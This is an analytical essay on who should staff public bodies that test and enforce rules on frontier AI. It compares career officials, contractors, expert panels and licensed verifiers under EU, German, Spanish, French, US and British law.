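# Who should staff government bodies that evaluate and enforce rules on frontier AI

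## What work do these bodies do, and who could do it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write software, answer research-level science questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. People can use the same skills to cause harm, and a model may also act in ways its developer did not intend. Several governments have therefore set up bodies to test these models, and since August 2026 the European Union has had the power to follow up its tests with orders and fines. Governments can staff these bodies with career officials, whom the state appoints under public law and can dismiss only on limited grounds. They can instead hire experts on temporary or private contracts, or combine the two.

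A government could also leave testing to the developers, who know their models best, but they would then be judging their own work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that the companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025. Models first beat biologists with doctorates on the institute's open-ended biology questions in 2024.

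### The chain of tasks

Evaluation means testing a model, or a developer's safeguards, to find out what the model can do and what risks it carries. Enforcement means using legal power to demand information, order changes, block a release or impose a penalty. Each is a bundle of smaller jobs. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, split an audit into developing the test, collecting evidence and judging it. With access to the model and the legal work included, the full chain has seven tasks:

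1. design a test
2. obtain access to the model
3. collect evidence
4. judge the evidence
5. decide what the law requires
6. order a change or impose a penalty
7. defend the decision in court

An example shows how different these jobs are. Suppose a developer releases a new model in the EU, and a virologist reports that it helped an untrained student through a difficult stage of growing a virus. The report reaches the EU's scientific panel of outside experts. A majority of the panel votes to alert the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

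**Designing the test.** The virologist's report is an anecdote, and the model may only have repeated a textbook. Someone has to define "dangerous help" in a way that can be measured. One option is a question set, which measures knowledge. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has one with more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which human experts score about 38%. Another option is to have the model write a laboratory protocol and grade it out of ten, where a score below five means that an essential component is missing. A third, the human uplift study, tests whether beginners get further with the model than with only the internet. Choosing among these tests takes biologists who know which steps usually stop beginners, and governments already look for them outside their own staff. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a recent test that AISI built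 with SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

**Obtaining access.** The public version of a model will often refuse a dangerous request, so testing it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. Testers therefore want a version without them. American testers get this by agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) covers Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and according to NIST, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. In the invented case, the Commission can compel access. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it may demand the developer's documents, and under *Article 92* it may demand access to the model itself, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights (the numbers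 produced by training that make up the model) and for the same access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also ask the developer to switch off any logging that would track the testers. Engineers have to work out what to ask for, but the demand is a legal act enforceable by a fine.

**Collecting the evidence.** Software can run a question set by itself, but an uplift study in a real laboratory takes much more work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned novices to AI help or to the internet alone, and ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Its advisory board included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. Few public bodies have a laboratory for such studies. In the invented case, the AI Office runs the question set itself and the Commission appoints independent experts for the laboratory work,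 as Article 92 allows.

**Judging the evidence.** Suppose the model beats the virologists on the questions and writes good protocols, but the novices who used it in the laboratory do no better than the others. Real studies have had similarly mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on tasks done at a computer. The laboratory trial found no such benefit. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the trial's transcripts to find out why. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they concluded that the models often gave wrong advice and that missing hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier. In the invented case, a newer model may give better advice, so a reassuring result from mid-2025 models may not apply to it, and competent experts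 could disagree about how far it applies.

**Deciding what the law requires.** *Article 93* lets the Commission request mitigation measures if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. No score on a biology test meets that standard automatically, so officials have to decide whether the mixed evidence does. They also have to decide separately whether the developer met its own duty to assess and reduce such risks, since a developer may have tested carefully and still missed something.

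**Ordering or penalising.** The AI Office would probably start with technical dialogue with the developer, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as its first tool of choice. If the developer offers to repair its safeguards, the Commission can make that promise binding. If not, it can request mitigation or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an urgent case, it can keep the model off the market on initial evidence of an infringement, before it opens proceedings for a fine. Under *Article 101*, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to answer. The developer's outside lawyers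 and technical experts may also examine the Commission's file, except for internal papers, under strict disclosure terms.

The Commission may have to defend a fine in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and the Commission then has to explain, from its records, why it chose the test it used and why it read the results as it did. By then, a tester on a short contract may have left for another job, possibly with an AI company.

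Most public testing bodies do none of the legal work in this chain. AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's centre now called CAISSI, work from voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes agreements, evaluations and guidelines, but no power to give orders. AISI passes its findings to companies, British officials and allied governments, who can choose whether to act on them. Even access to models depends on goodwill. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. The minister said in October 2026 that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

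### The kinds of staff

Six kinds of people or organisations could do some part of this work. National rules differ, and the table gives the usual arrangement.

| Kind | Who pays | Who can dismiss them or end the work | Loyalty and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career official: a public servant with protected tenure | The state | The state, on limited legal grounds and after a formal procedure | Duty to serve the state within the law; secrecy outlasts the job |
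| Fixed-term official: a public employee on a contract for a set period, without protected tenure | The state | The state, under the contract; it can also let the contract run out | Much the same duties while in post; secrecy outlasts the job |
| Secondee: a person on loan from another employer | Often the home employer, sometimes with repayment by the host | Only the home employer can dismiss; the host can end the loan | Duties to both employers; secrecy towards the host under the loan agreement and general law |
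| Contractor: a private person or firm with a defined task | The government, by fee | The government can end the contract; a firm's staff answer to the firm | Whatever the contract and general secrecy law require |
| Member of an expert panel: an outside specialist who advises or tests part-time | The public body, often per task | The appointing body, on grounds in the panel's rules | Independent judgement, public declaration of interests, secrecy |
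| Licensed verifier: a private organisation that the government approves to audit AI developers | Today, usually the developer; some proposals would use a common fund | The government can withdraw approval; a paying client can go elsewhere unless the law stops it | Licence conditions, plus confidentiality towards the developer |

Career and fixed-term officials may owe nearly the same duties, but fixed-term officials are more exposed to pressure when a minister dislikes a finding, or when their contract is about to end and they need another job. Secondees expect to return to a home employer that still controls their career, which is a problem if that employer is an AI developer, though not if it is a university.

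The law can set detailed conditions for part-time posts, as it does for the EU's scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, on renewable two-year terms. The Commission pays them for particular tasks that the AI Office requests. Members may not work for or contract with an AI provider where that could affect their independence, and the Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or secrecy. The AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires members to refuse instructions from anyone, whereas a career official normally takes instructions from a superior. The categories also overlap in practice. For the laboratory work in the biology case, the Commission could appoint a panel member directly, pick someone from a standing list or hire a firm through public procurement.

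Licensed verifiers are mostly an American idea, and the US bills call them independent verification organizations. Kalkar and colleagues count several versions. A California law passed in September 2026 lets a state agency designate verifiers, but developers don't have to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to be audited yearly by competent auditors who are financially independent of them, but its law names no public body to approve the auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have the Commerce Department license verifiers to assess the largest developers every six months.

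### Three separate questions

People who want testing to stay "in government" may mean that the body should be public, that its staff should be public employees, or that those employees should have protected tenure. An institution can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of a British government department, but its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, mentions secondments and consulting contracts as well as ordinary employment, so some of the people working there may not be public employees. Publicly funded bodies can also be independent of government. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces a laboratory that will receive £100 million from the British government but operate as an independent non-profit organisation. It will work on detecting outbreaks and developing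 treatments, not on testing models, but a government could set up a testing body in the same way.

Tenure is a separate condition from public ownership and public employment. CAISSI belongs to the US Commerce Department, but its director still lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The three conditions guard against different dangers. A public body answers to elected politicians, public employment places staff under public-service duties, and tenure is supposed to let them report unwelcome results without losing their jobs. Someone who mainly fears industry influence may care most about who pays the testers, while someone who fears interference from ministers will look first at who can dismiss them.

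### The main positions

The most traditional view is that career officials should do all of this work, or at least every step that affects a company's rights, because many legal systems reserve acts of public authority to them. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, and that private firms under public oversight do most of the governance and security audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours mostly private auditors, with the state setting standards and punishing negligent audits. It argues that governments would struggle to keep up with the technology and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres assess models under contract while federal agencies keep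 the final decision. The same organisation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that an independent clearinghouse accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer choose their own.

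## Which state functions are reserved to career officials, and why?

The sovereign-functions doctrine reserves acts of public authority to career officials. Several countries include it in their constitution or a civil service statute, and it affects who may arrest a suspect, impose a fine or order a company to stop selling a product. The United States draws a related line between federal employees and contractors, but it doesn't depend on tenure. Germany's constitution contains the doctrine, and the country's constitutional court has examined it closely.

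### Germany's rule

Article 33(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the state, as a rule, to give the permanent exercise of sovereign powers to career officials (*Beamte*), whom it describes as people in a "relationship of service and loyalty defined by public law". This English wording comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on a dispute over psychiatric clinics, *Decision regarding the privatisation of institutions for the execution of measures* (2012). The full ruling, *Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 January 2012* (2012), explains how to read the rule.

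The court defined only the clearest case of exercising sovereign powers, in which an authority directly restricts a constitutionally protected liberty by command or coercion. An arrest qualifies by this definition, and so does an order to withdraw a product from sale. The court left open whether the term covers more. Fisahn and Viotto's *Privatisierung und Public-Private-Partnership* (2008) reported that lawyers agreed it does. In their account, a power is sovereign if its holder can make binding decisions unilaterally across a wide field, so an office that grants benefits may also hold sovereign powers.

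Whether the exercise of a power is permanent depends on how long the state hands it over, not on how often the holder uses it. A government therefore can't escape the rule by arguing that its staff seldom use force. The permanence condition originally excluded functions that would soon disappear, such as those of certain food and commerce agencies.

The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, but not so many that they become the norm, although the court admitted that any baseline for counting them would be somewhat arbitrary. A government must also give a reason specific to the task, and an exception is harder to justify the more the task affects people's fundamental rights. The drafters of the Basic Law had mentioned municipal services, welfare work and the use of honorary officials as examples. The court added from its own earlier decisions that teaching is mostly not an exercise of sovereign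 power, and that some functions need a degree of independence from the state for constitutional reasons.

An official's bond with the state differs in kind from an employment contract because statute, rather than negotiation, fixes the official's rights and duties. The French *Code général de la fonction publique* (2024) likewise places civil servants in a position defined by statute and regulation. According to the German court, a professional civil service on these terms is meant to make it likely that people who wield state power over citizens are qualified, loyal and law-abiding.

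### The ruling on forensic clinics

In April 2008, nurses at a forensic psychiatric clinic in Haina, in the German state of Hesse, locked up a patient by force after an aggressive outburst and told the duty doctor only afterwards. Hesse had recently turned its forensic clinics, which hold offenders sent for treatment by a criminal court, into non-profit limited companies. Each company was an entrusted private body (*Beliehener*), one that exercises public powers given to it by statute, under state supervision. The patient argued that the nurses worked for a company and that only civil servants could lawfully order and carry out his seclusion.

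The court rejected his complaint, but held that Hesse needed a proper reason for an exception to Article 33(4). It reasoned that the article applies to private companies too, because otherwise a state could avoid the rule simply by delegating the work. The court also held that the article applies even though force made up only a small part of a nurse's job. It reasoned that detaining offenders belongs to the core of sovereign power, and that someone with coercive powers over inmates exercises them even when nobody needs restraining, because the inmates know that the powers exist.

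Hesse's reason was to keep forensic and general psychiatry in the same group of hospitals, which it expected to help with recruitment, training and the quality of treatment. The clinic's medical director added that most inmates had been psychiatric patients before they were committed and would need care again after release.

The court accepted this reason because Hesse had kept close control of the clinics. A public welfare agency owned all the companies, directly or through a holding company, so no private owner could profit from holding patients longer or spending less on their care. The law left discretionary decisions about patients' rights to the senior doctors, who remained employees of the agency. There were only 21 such employees across six hospitals. Nurses could order seclusion only when danger was imminent, and they had to inform the head of the clinic without delay. The head took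 no instructions from the company on such matters and could veto appointments to the clinic's staff. The ministry supervised the whole system and set its budget.

Saving money does not by itself justify an exception. Career officials may cost more than other staff in almost any job, so a government could use that argument against the entire rule. Cost can count if something about the particular task makes officials unusually expensive for the protection they bring. For example, a state could not rely on the general cost of civil service pensions, but it might be able to show that a function would need a large permanent staff for very little work.

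The evidence that privatisation had done no harm was thin. It came largely from the Hessian government and the heads of the privatised clinics, and the court warned that such witnesses might be biased. The court relied more on the safeguards and expected the legislature to keep watching the results. The ruling also gives little support for handing such powers to a profit-making firm, since public ownership was one of the main reasons Hesse won.

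Fisahn and Viotto had proposed a further test before the ruling. In their view, a transfer of powers is more likely to break the rule if it comes close to the state's core task of providing security, and if the private party makes evaluative decisions as well as technical ones. They criticised the Federal Administrative Court for failing to examine this in a 2005 case about private control of hazardous waste. The distinction between technical and evaluative decisions would matter to any technical regulator, because its staff take measurements and also judge what they mean.

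### Spain and France

Article 9.2 of Spain's basic statute of public employees looks stricter than the German rule. It reserves to public officials all functions that involve direct or indirect participation in public powers or in safeguarding the general interests of the state. It lacks the German qualifier "as a rule", although each administration's own legislation sets the detailed terms. According to *Ejercicio de potestades administrativas y relaciones de puestos de trabajo* (Gamero-Casado, 2025), the wording comes from European case law on which jobs a state may keep for its own nationals. The drafter of the Spanish text meant it to cover only acts that people must obey and that the state can enforce. Spanish courts and lawyers have since come to regard grants and contract awards as exercises of administrative power too, so the same words can now cover far more than he intended.

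The Spanish Supreme Court has not settled how much work outsiders may do before an official signs the decision. In 2020 it annulled a penalty imposed by a river authority that had used a state-owned company to run all its penalty proceedings. Officials took the final decisions but based them on files and proposals the company had prepared, and the court called this a covert privatisation. In 2023 it upheld an arrangement in which another state-owned company processed a mass of compensation claims for a ministry and drafted the decisions. The work was a response to an exceptional situation, the ministry kept control, and nobody was being punished. The court was stricter again in 2024, when it annulled a town's staffing plan because a private firm had written it and the town had adopted it unchanged.

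Gamero-Casado thinks the 2024 decision goes too far. By the same logic, he argues, a public body could not buy software that automates its decisions unless it changed the software first. He advises officials to record in the file that they have checked the substance of an outsider's proposal, even if they agree with every word, because a signature alone may not satisfy the court.

A 1984 Spanish statute also lets the central government give posts to contract employees if the work needs specialised technical knowledge and no corps of officials has the necessary training. Private staff may gather material for an official's decision. For example, they can photograph badly parked cars as long as an official reviews the pictures before opening penalty proceedings. Their reports don't carry the presumption of accuracy that an official's report does. A government bill before parliament in mid-2025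 would define the reserved functions more precisely. Its list includes inspection, compliance monitoring, penalties, licences and the preparation of formal decisions.

It is less clear whether the Spanish rule requires protected tenure. Article 9.2 appears under the heading "career officials", as Gamero Casado's *La delimitación de funciones entre las distintas clases de personal* (2023) points out, but its text refers to "public officials". Local police forces have long used interim officers, who are officials with less security of tenure. The Supreme Court ruled this unlawful in June 2019. Three months later the Constitutional Court allowed it, and in 2020 the Supreme Court changed its position and let interim officers carry firearms. The Constitutional Court did, however, stop contract employees from working as police auxiliaries with powers of command, so an armed police officer must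 be an official but does not need permanent tenure.

The French rule concerns nationality. Citizens of other EU countries can join the French civil service, except in posts whose duties are inseparable from the exercise of sovereignty or involve participation in the prerogatives of public power. The authorities identify these posts case by case and do not exclude whole professions or corps, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. France could therefore close one inspector's job to other EU citizens and leave a similar job open, depending on the powers each carries. The rule does not determine whether the French citizen in the closed post must have tenure.

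### The European Union's narrower test

The Spanish and French rules echo European free-movement law, which has a different aim from the German constitution. EU citizens may work or set up a business in any member state, but the treaties make exceptions for employment in the public service and for activities connected with official authority. A government that could define these terms itself might close much of its labour market to citizens of other member states. The EU's Court of Justice has therefore interpreted them narrowly.

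An activity can be necessary to a state decision without being an exercise of state authority. Belgium would not let Jean Reyners, a Dutch national with a Belgian doctorate in law, practise as an advocate because he was not Belgian. In *Jean Reyners v Belgian State* (1974), the government of Luxembourg argued that an advocate's work was an indivisible part of the administration of justice. The Court of Justice held that the treaty exception allowing states to reserve work for their own nationals covers only activities with a "direct and specific connexion with the exercise of official authority". Advising clients and defending them in court do not meet that test, even if the law makes a lawyer compulsory.

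The court took a similar approach to public employees in *Commission c. Belgique* (1980), a case about jobs with the Belgian railways and other public employers. A state may reserve a post for its nationals only if the holder takes part in exercising public power and in safeguarding the general interests of the state, rather than merely working for a public employer. Such a post presupposes a special allegiance to the state. Gamero-Casado quotes a European Commission list of jobs that fell outside this exception in the court's early cases, including nurses, teachers, civil researchers, plumbers and gardeners.

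Later cases added a test of proportion. The captain of a merchant ship has police powers on board, but according to summaries in the European Commission's *Case law*, a state can reserve the post only if captains use those powers regularly and they are more than a very minor part of the job. In 2014 the court applied this reasoning to a Greek citizen who had become president of an Italian port authority, ruling that Italy could not exclude him if his powers of command were a marginal part of a mainly technical and financial job. The German approach is almost the reverse, because a nurse who rarely uses force still holds a sovereign power permanently.

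The court also doesn't count auxiliary and preparatory work as exercising public authority, provided that the body it supports keeps its own power to assess and decide. According to Gamero-Casado, this condition appears in a 2017 judgment about Hungarian notaries. It suggests where public authority begins, but it doesn't settle who should exercise it. European law lets a state reserve certain posts for its nationals, and the state may then fill them with career officials or contract staff.

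### The reasons for the rule, and the objections

**Loyalty** is the oldest reason. An official who serves only the state should have no private employer whose interests compete with the law. The German court adds that Article 33(4) exists partly for the benefit of citizens whose rights are at stake, not to serve officials' personal interests. Critics answer that the law can attach the same duties to a task, whoever performs it. The nurses in Hesse had to respect patients' rights just as civil servants would have, and the state could supervise them closely. Some provisions of the French civil service code also cover contract staff, including those of independent authorities. But equal duties don't remove the pressure on staff who will soon need another job.

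**Continuity** matters because some public tasks cannot stop. German career officials may not strike, whereas employees on ordinary contracts generally can. The Constitutional Court accepted that staff at Hesse's clinics might strike, but thought emergency staffing could protect patients and the public. A government can therefore deal with strikes without giving everyone tenure, but emergency staffing won't replace a specialist who leaves before a case reaches court.

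**Legal accountability** in German law means that every official decision must trace back to the voters through what the Constitutional Court calls a chain of legitimation. Officials are linked to voters by appointment, since voters elect a parliament, parliament supports a government, and the government appoints officials who appoint others. The content of their decisions is linked to voters by the statutes and instructions they must follow. A strong link of one kind can offset a weak link of the other. The nurses in Hesse had a weak link by appointment because a company had hired them, but they also had little discretion and worked under a publicly employed doctor. This part of the ruling supports public control more than career status, because the senior doctors the chain depended on were public employees, but the law did not require them to be career officials.

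A secure salary and pension are supposed to make career officials **less likely to take bribes**, because an official who takes one risks losing both. A temporary employee has less to lose. The usual reply is that criminal law can cover both groups. The German Criminal Code, for example, treats people appointed to carry out public administration as public officials under bribery law, whether or not they have career status. The two groups then face similar criminal penalties, though they may still not be equally tempted to take bribes.

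**Resistance to political pressure** depends more directly on protection from dismissal. The Spanish legal scholar Cantero Martínez, whom Gamero-Casado cites, considers this the ultimate reason for reserving functions to officials. She therefore finds Spain's treatment of interim staff incoherent. An interim police officer counts as an official and may exercise authority, but a permanent contract employee may not, despite having a more secure job. If independence is the aim, the law should depend on job security rather than official status.

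Some critics suspect that the doctrine mainly protects officials from competition, and a Catalan case gives them some support. The town of Santa Perpètua de Mogoda had opened 143 posts, about 60% of its total, to both officials and contract employees. In December 2024, the regional high court annulled the plan after a complaint based on equal access to public posts, partly because it held that open competition put officials at a disadvantage. Gamero-Casado agrees with the result but finds this reasoning obscure, and guesses that the judges were thinking of the harder entrance examinations that officials must pass. If so, their concern was selecting staff on merit, which a government could also do by giving contract applicants an equally hard examination.

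States also depart from the doctrine when it suits them. Contract employees of the Bank of Spain inspect banks and exercise public authority because a statute allows it. The Spanish scholars Parada Vázquez and Fuentetaja Pastor have called this arrangement hypocritical. In Hesse's forensic clinics, civil servants had become uncommon even among managers long before the privatisation, and experts told the Constitutional Court that this was a general trend in Germany. Many of the people with power over detained patients were therefore already ordinary employees. The court treated this experience as a point in favour of the exception. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since a state that ignores the rule for long enough can cite its own practice as a reason to continue. But the experience is still evidence that people without career status can do such work under supervision.

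### Can only officials act for the public?

These reasons all concern results, so they would mostly no longer apply if contract staff proved as loyal and independent as officials. Some philosophers believe there would still be something wrong with using contract staff for this work.

Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), argue that certain acts have their meaning only if the state performs them. In their central example, punishment, a prison sentence expresses the community's condemnation of a crime. In their view, a private company cannot express that condemnation on the community's behalf, however well it runs the prison. To act for the state, people must defer to the state's view of the public interest rather than their own. Dorfman and Harel think this requires a shared practice in which civil servants work under politicians who can guide them and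 step in at any time. A contractor is not part of that practice. The contract sets the contractor's duties in advance, and the contractor uses its own judgement on anything the contract doesn't cover.

Chiara Cordelli reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *The Privatized State* (2020). She starts from Kant's idea that a legitimate state frees people from subjection to one another's private wills. Laws always leave gaps, and whoever fills them partly decides what rights and duties other people have. If a private organisation fills those gaps, citizens are again subject to a private will, even if the organisation is competent and a government has hired it. Her objection therefore applies most strongly to private actors with wide discretion, and much less to a firm that carries out precise instructions.

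The most direct objection, made in Alexander Volokh's *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction* (2012), is that an official is also a private individual who has agreed to work for the state for pay. A contract can bind a firm to detailed instructions and let the government change them, while a public employee may have broad discretion and little supervision. If so, the legal label is less informative than the actual relationship. Defenders can reply that public office places a person in a lasting institution with its own duties, which a single contract doesn't do. But they then have to show that the institution actually works this way, which brings back some of the practical questions the argument was meant to avoid.

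Even if Dorfman, Harel and Cordelli are right about private contractors, their arguments don't establish a need for tenure. A public employee on a three-year contract can follow ministerial guidance and fill gaps in the law as part of a public institution. Tenure might even be a problem for Dorfman and Harel, because it makes officials harder for politicians to direct. Expert bodies whose members must refuse instructions, such as the EU's scientific panel on AI, might pose the same problem. A government that wants its experts to report unwelcome findings has to limit politicians' influence over them, but on Dorfman and Harel's view, this makes it harder to say that the experts are acting for the state.

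## What may American and British agencies hand to contractors?

The United States and Britain have no equivalent of Germany's Article 33(4). In both countries a government employee on a fixed-term contract may sign the same order as a colleague with thirty years' service. American rules reserve some tasks for federal employees and allow contractors to do the others. British law lets ministers pass all but a short list of their functions to contractors, if Parliament approves.

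### The American definition

In the United States, an inherently governmental function is work that federal employees must do and contractors may not. In the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, Congress defined it as a function "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. This definition is nearly circular, and agencies also used others. Congress later asked the White House budget office for a single definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014), the office kept the 1998 Act's wording and added two tests for applying it.

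The tests appear in the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The **nature test** covers sovereign powers, such as arresting someone, sentencing a criminal to prison or representing the country in an intergovernmental body. Only federal employees may exercise these powers, however little discretion the task involves.

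The **discretion test** covers decisions that commit the government to one course of action when others were available. A contractor may make such a decision only if existing policy sets a range of acceptable choices and officials supervise the result, giving final approval where necessary. Contractors can still use their judgement to recommend actions, choose techniques, and decide whom to consult and how often to test. Gathering information and giving advice don't normally count as inherently governmental, so a laboratory can usually test a product for an agency even if its report leads to a ban.

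An official's formal approval isn't enough if the contractor's work is so extensive, or so close to the final product, that the official has nothing left to decide. The policy letter treats this as a breach. Agencies therefore need enough trained employees to evaluate the work independently throughout the contract. If officials won't have time to review a contractor's decisions, the agency may have to do the work itself. The Spanish Supreme Court had a similar concern when it annulled the river authority's penalty.

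Contractors may do two further categories of work under conditions. Functions **closely associated** with inherently governmental ones are close enough to official decisions to influence them. Agencies must give special consideration to using their own employees for this work, and must supervise any contractor more closely than usual. A **critical function** is one an agency needs to carry out and keep control of its mission. Contractors can perform critical functions if the agency keeps enough expertise to oversee them and to continue the work if a contractor fails. About 30,000 people sent the procurement office a form letter asking it to reserve both categories for federal employees, but the final policy left them open to contractors.

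The policy letter's lists separate several tasks that an inspector or enforcement agency might otherwise treat as one job:

| Area | Federal employees only | Contractors may do it, with closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Deciding what a regulation contains and how it applies | Supporting the drafting of regulations; advising officials on what the law means |
| Inspection | Approving inspections and licensing actions | Providing inspection services |
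| Disputes and penalties | Controlling prosecutions; deciding cases | Serving as an arbitrator |
| Information | Approving most answers to freedom of information requests | Preparing those answers; work that gives access to confidential business information |

Only federal employees may collect and control fines, unless a statute allows private collection. But contractors may collect fixed or easily calculated fines from visitors to places such as national parks.

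The procurement office advised agencies to classify individual activities rather than whole functions, because one function can contain several kinds of work. The Federation of American Scientists wants to use federally funded research centres to assess AI models. Under this policy, those centres can do critical work and work closely associated with inherently governmental functions, but not inherently governmental work itself.

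Officials have been rewriting the federal acquisition rules since 2025 but have kept the reserved list. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7*, told contracting staff at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, that the subpart on inherently governmental functions would stay, with edits for clarity. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that almost all agencies have adopted interim texts like this one, and that a rule proposed in June 2026 would move the subpart to the chapter on service contracts. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that by September the government had proposed eight of the twelve rules it needs for the complete rewrite but had set no date for final versions.

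Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that "providing inspection services" used to be a separate item in the list of tasks open to contractors and now appears under contract management support. The list is only illustrative, and the policy letter still lists inspection services separately, but the edit could confuse readers, who might conclude that contractors may inspect only other contractors' work and not a regulated company.

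Agencies can also bring in individual experts through advisory committees or through personal services contracts authorised by statute, because the rules don't apply to either. Under a personal services contract, the agency supervises an outsider much like an employee. Before signing any other service contract, the agency must have a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental.

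The American policy has a different purpose from the German doctrine. The procurement office wants officials to make important decisions because they answer to the President and must follow the laws on federal employees' conduct. This reasoning doesn't require officials to be independent of the President.

### The constitutional limits

The Constitution limits what American agencies may hand to contractors, whatever their contracting policies say. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that Congress had given regulatory power to private people whose interests could conflict with those of the businesses they regulated. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices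 and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Since then, the main question has been whether the private body is subordinate to a public one.

American courts have disagreed about how much power Congress may give a private regulator in horseracing. In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit authority in charge of writing and enforcing national doping and safety rules, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The federal appeals court in New Orleans held the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC could check whether the authority's rules were consistent with the statute but could not revise them on policy grounds. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the new rulemaking provisions but rejected the enforcement provisions, because the authority still decided whom to investigate and charge, and the FTC could step in only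 afterwards. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. One reasoned that the FTC could use its new power to control enforcement in advance.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the horseracing cases back to the appeals courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set a charge on telecommunications firms. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the company only made recommendations and the commission kept the power to decide.

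The policy letter is stricter in one respect, since under it, it also matters whether officials have the time and expertise to use their power. A law that let a licensed verifier ban an AI model without agency review would be open to challenge under these cases. It would be much safer legally to have the verifier recommend a ban to the Commerce Department, even if the department nearly always agreed.

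The Appointments Clause limits who may hold power inside the government. Anyone who holds a continuing post and exercises significant federal authority is an officer of the United States. The President must appoint the most senior officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint the others.

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), a financial adviser challenged a penalty because Securities and Exchange Commission staff, rather than the commissioners, had chosen the judge who heard his case. The Supreme Court held that the agency's judges were officers because they ran trials, ruled on evidence and could punish misconduct at hearings. The adviser won a new hearing before a different judge.

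*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges in the Commerce Department, which also runs CAISI. The judges could cancel a patent, and no superior in the executive branch could review the decision. The Supreme Court ruled that officers appointed by a department head could not have that much unreviewable power, and it gave the director of the patent office authority to review the judges' decisions.

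A department that wanted to fine AI developers through its own hearings would have to follow both rulings. A tester who only measures a model and reports the result probably isn't an officer, because the report doesn't bind anyone, but a hearing judge almost certainly is. Neither ruling requires the judge to have protected tenure, so a properly appointed judge could serve a fixed term.

### Who can dismiss American officials?

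For most of the last century, Congress could protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal without cause. The Supreme Court largely ended this on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. By six votes to three, it held that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history.

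The majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. Commissioners who could fine AI developers or block a model would be doing that, so Congress probably couldn't protect them from dismissal. Congress might have a better case for protecting commissioners who only ran voluntary tests, although the Court did not define the outer limits of executive power.

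Congress can also require a quorum or a supermajority vote, and the Court has never questioned Congress's general power to set procedures for agencies. For example, Congress could require agencies to publish test results, which could make the results harder to suppress even if the President could dismiss the people who produced them.

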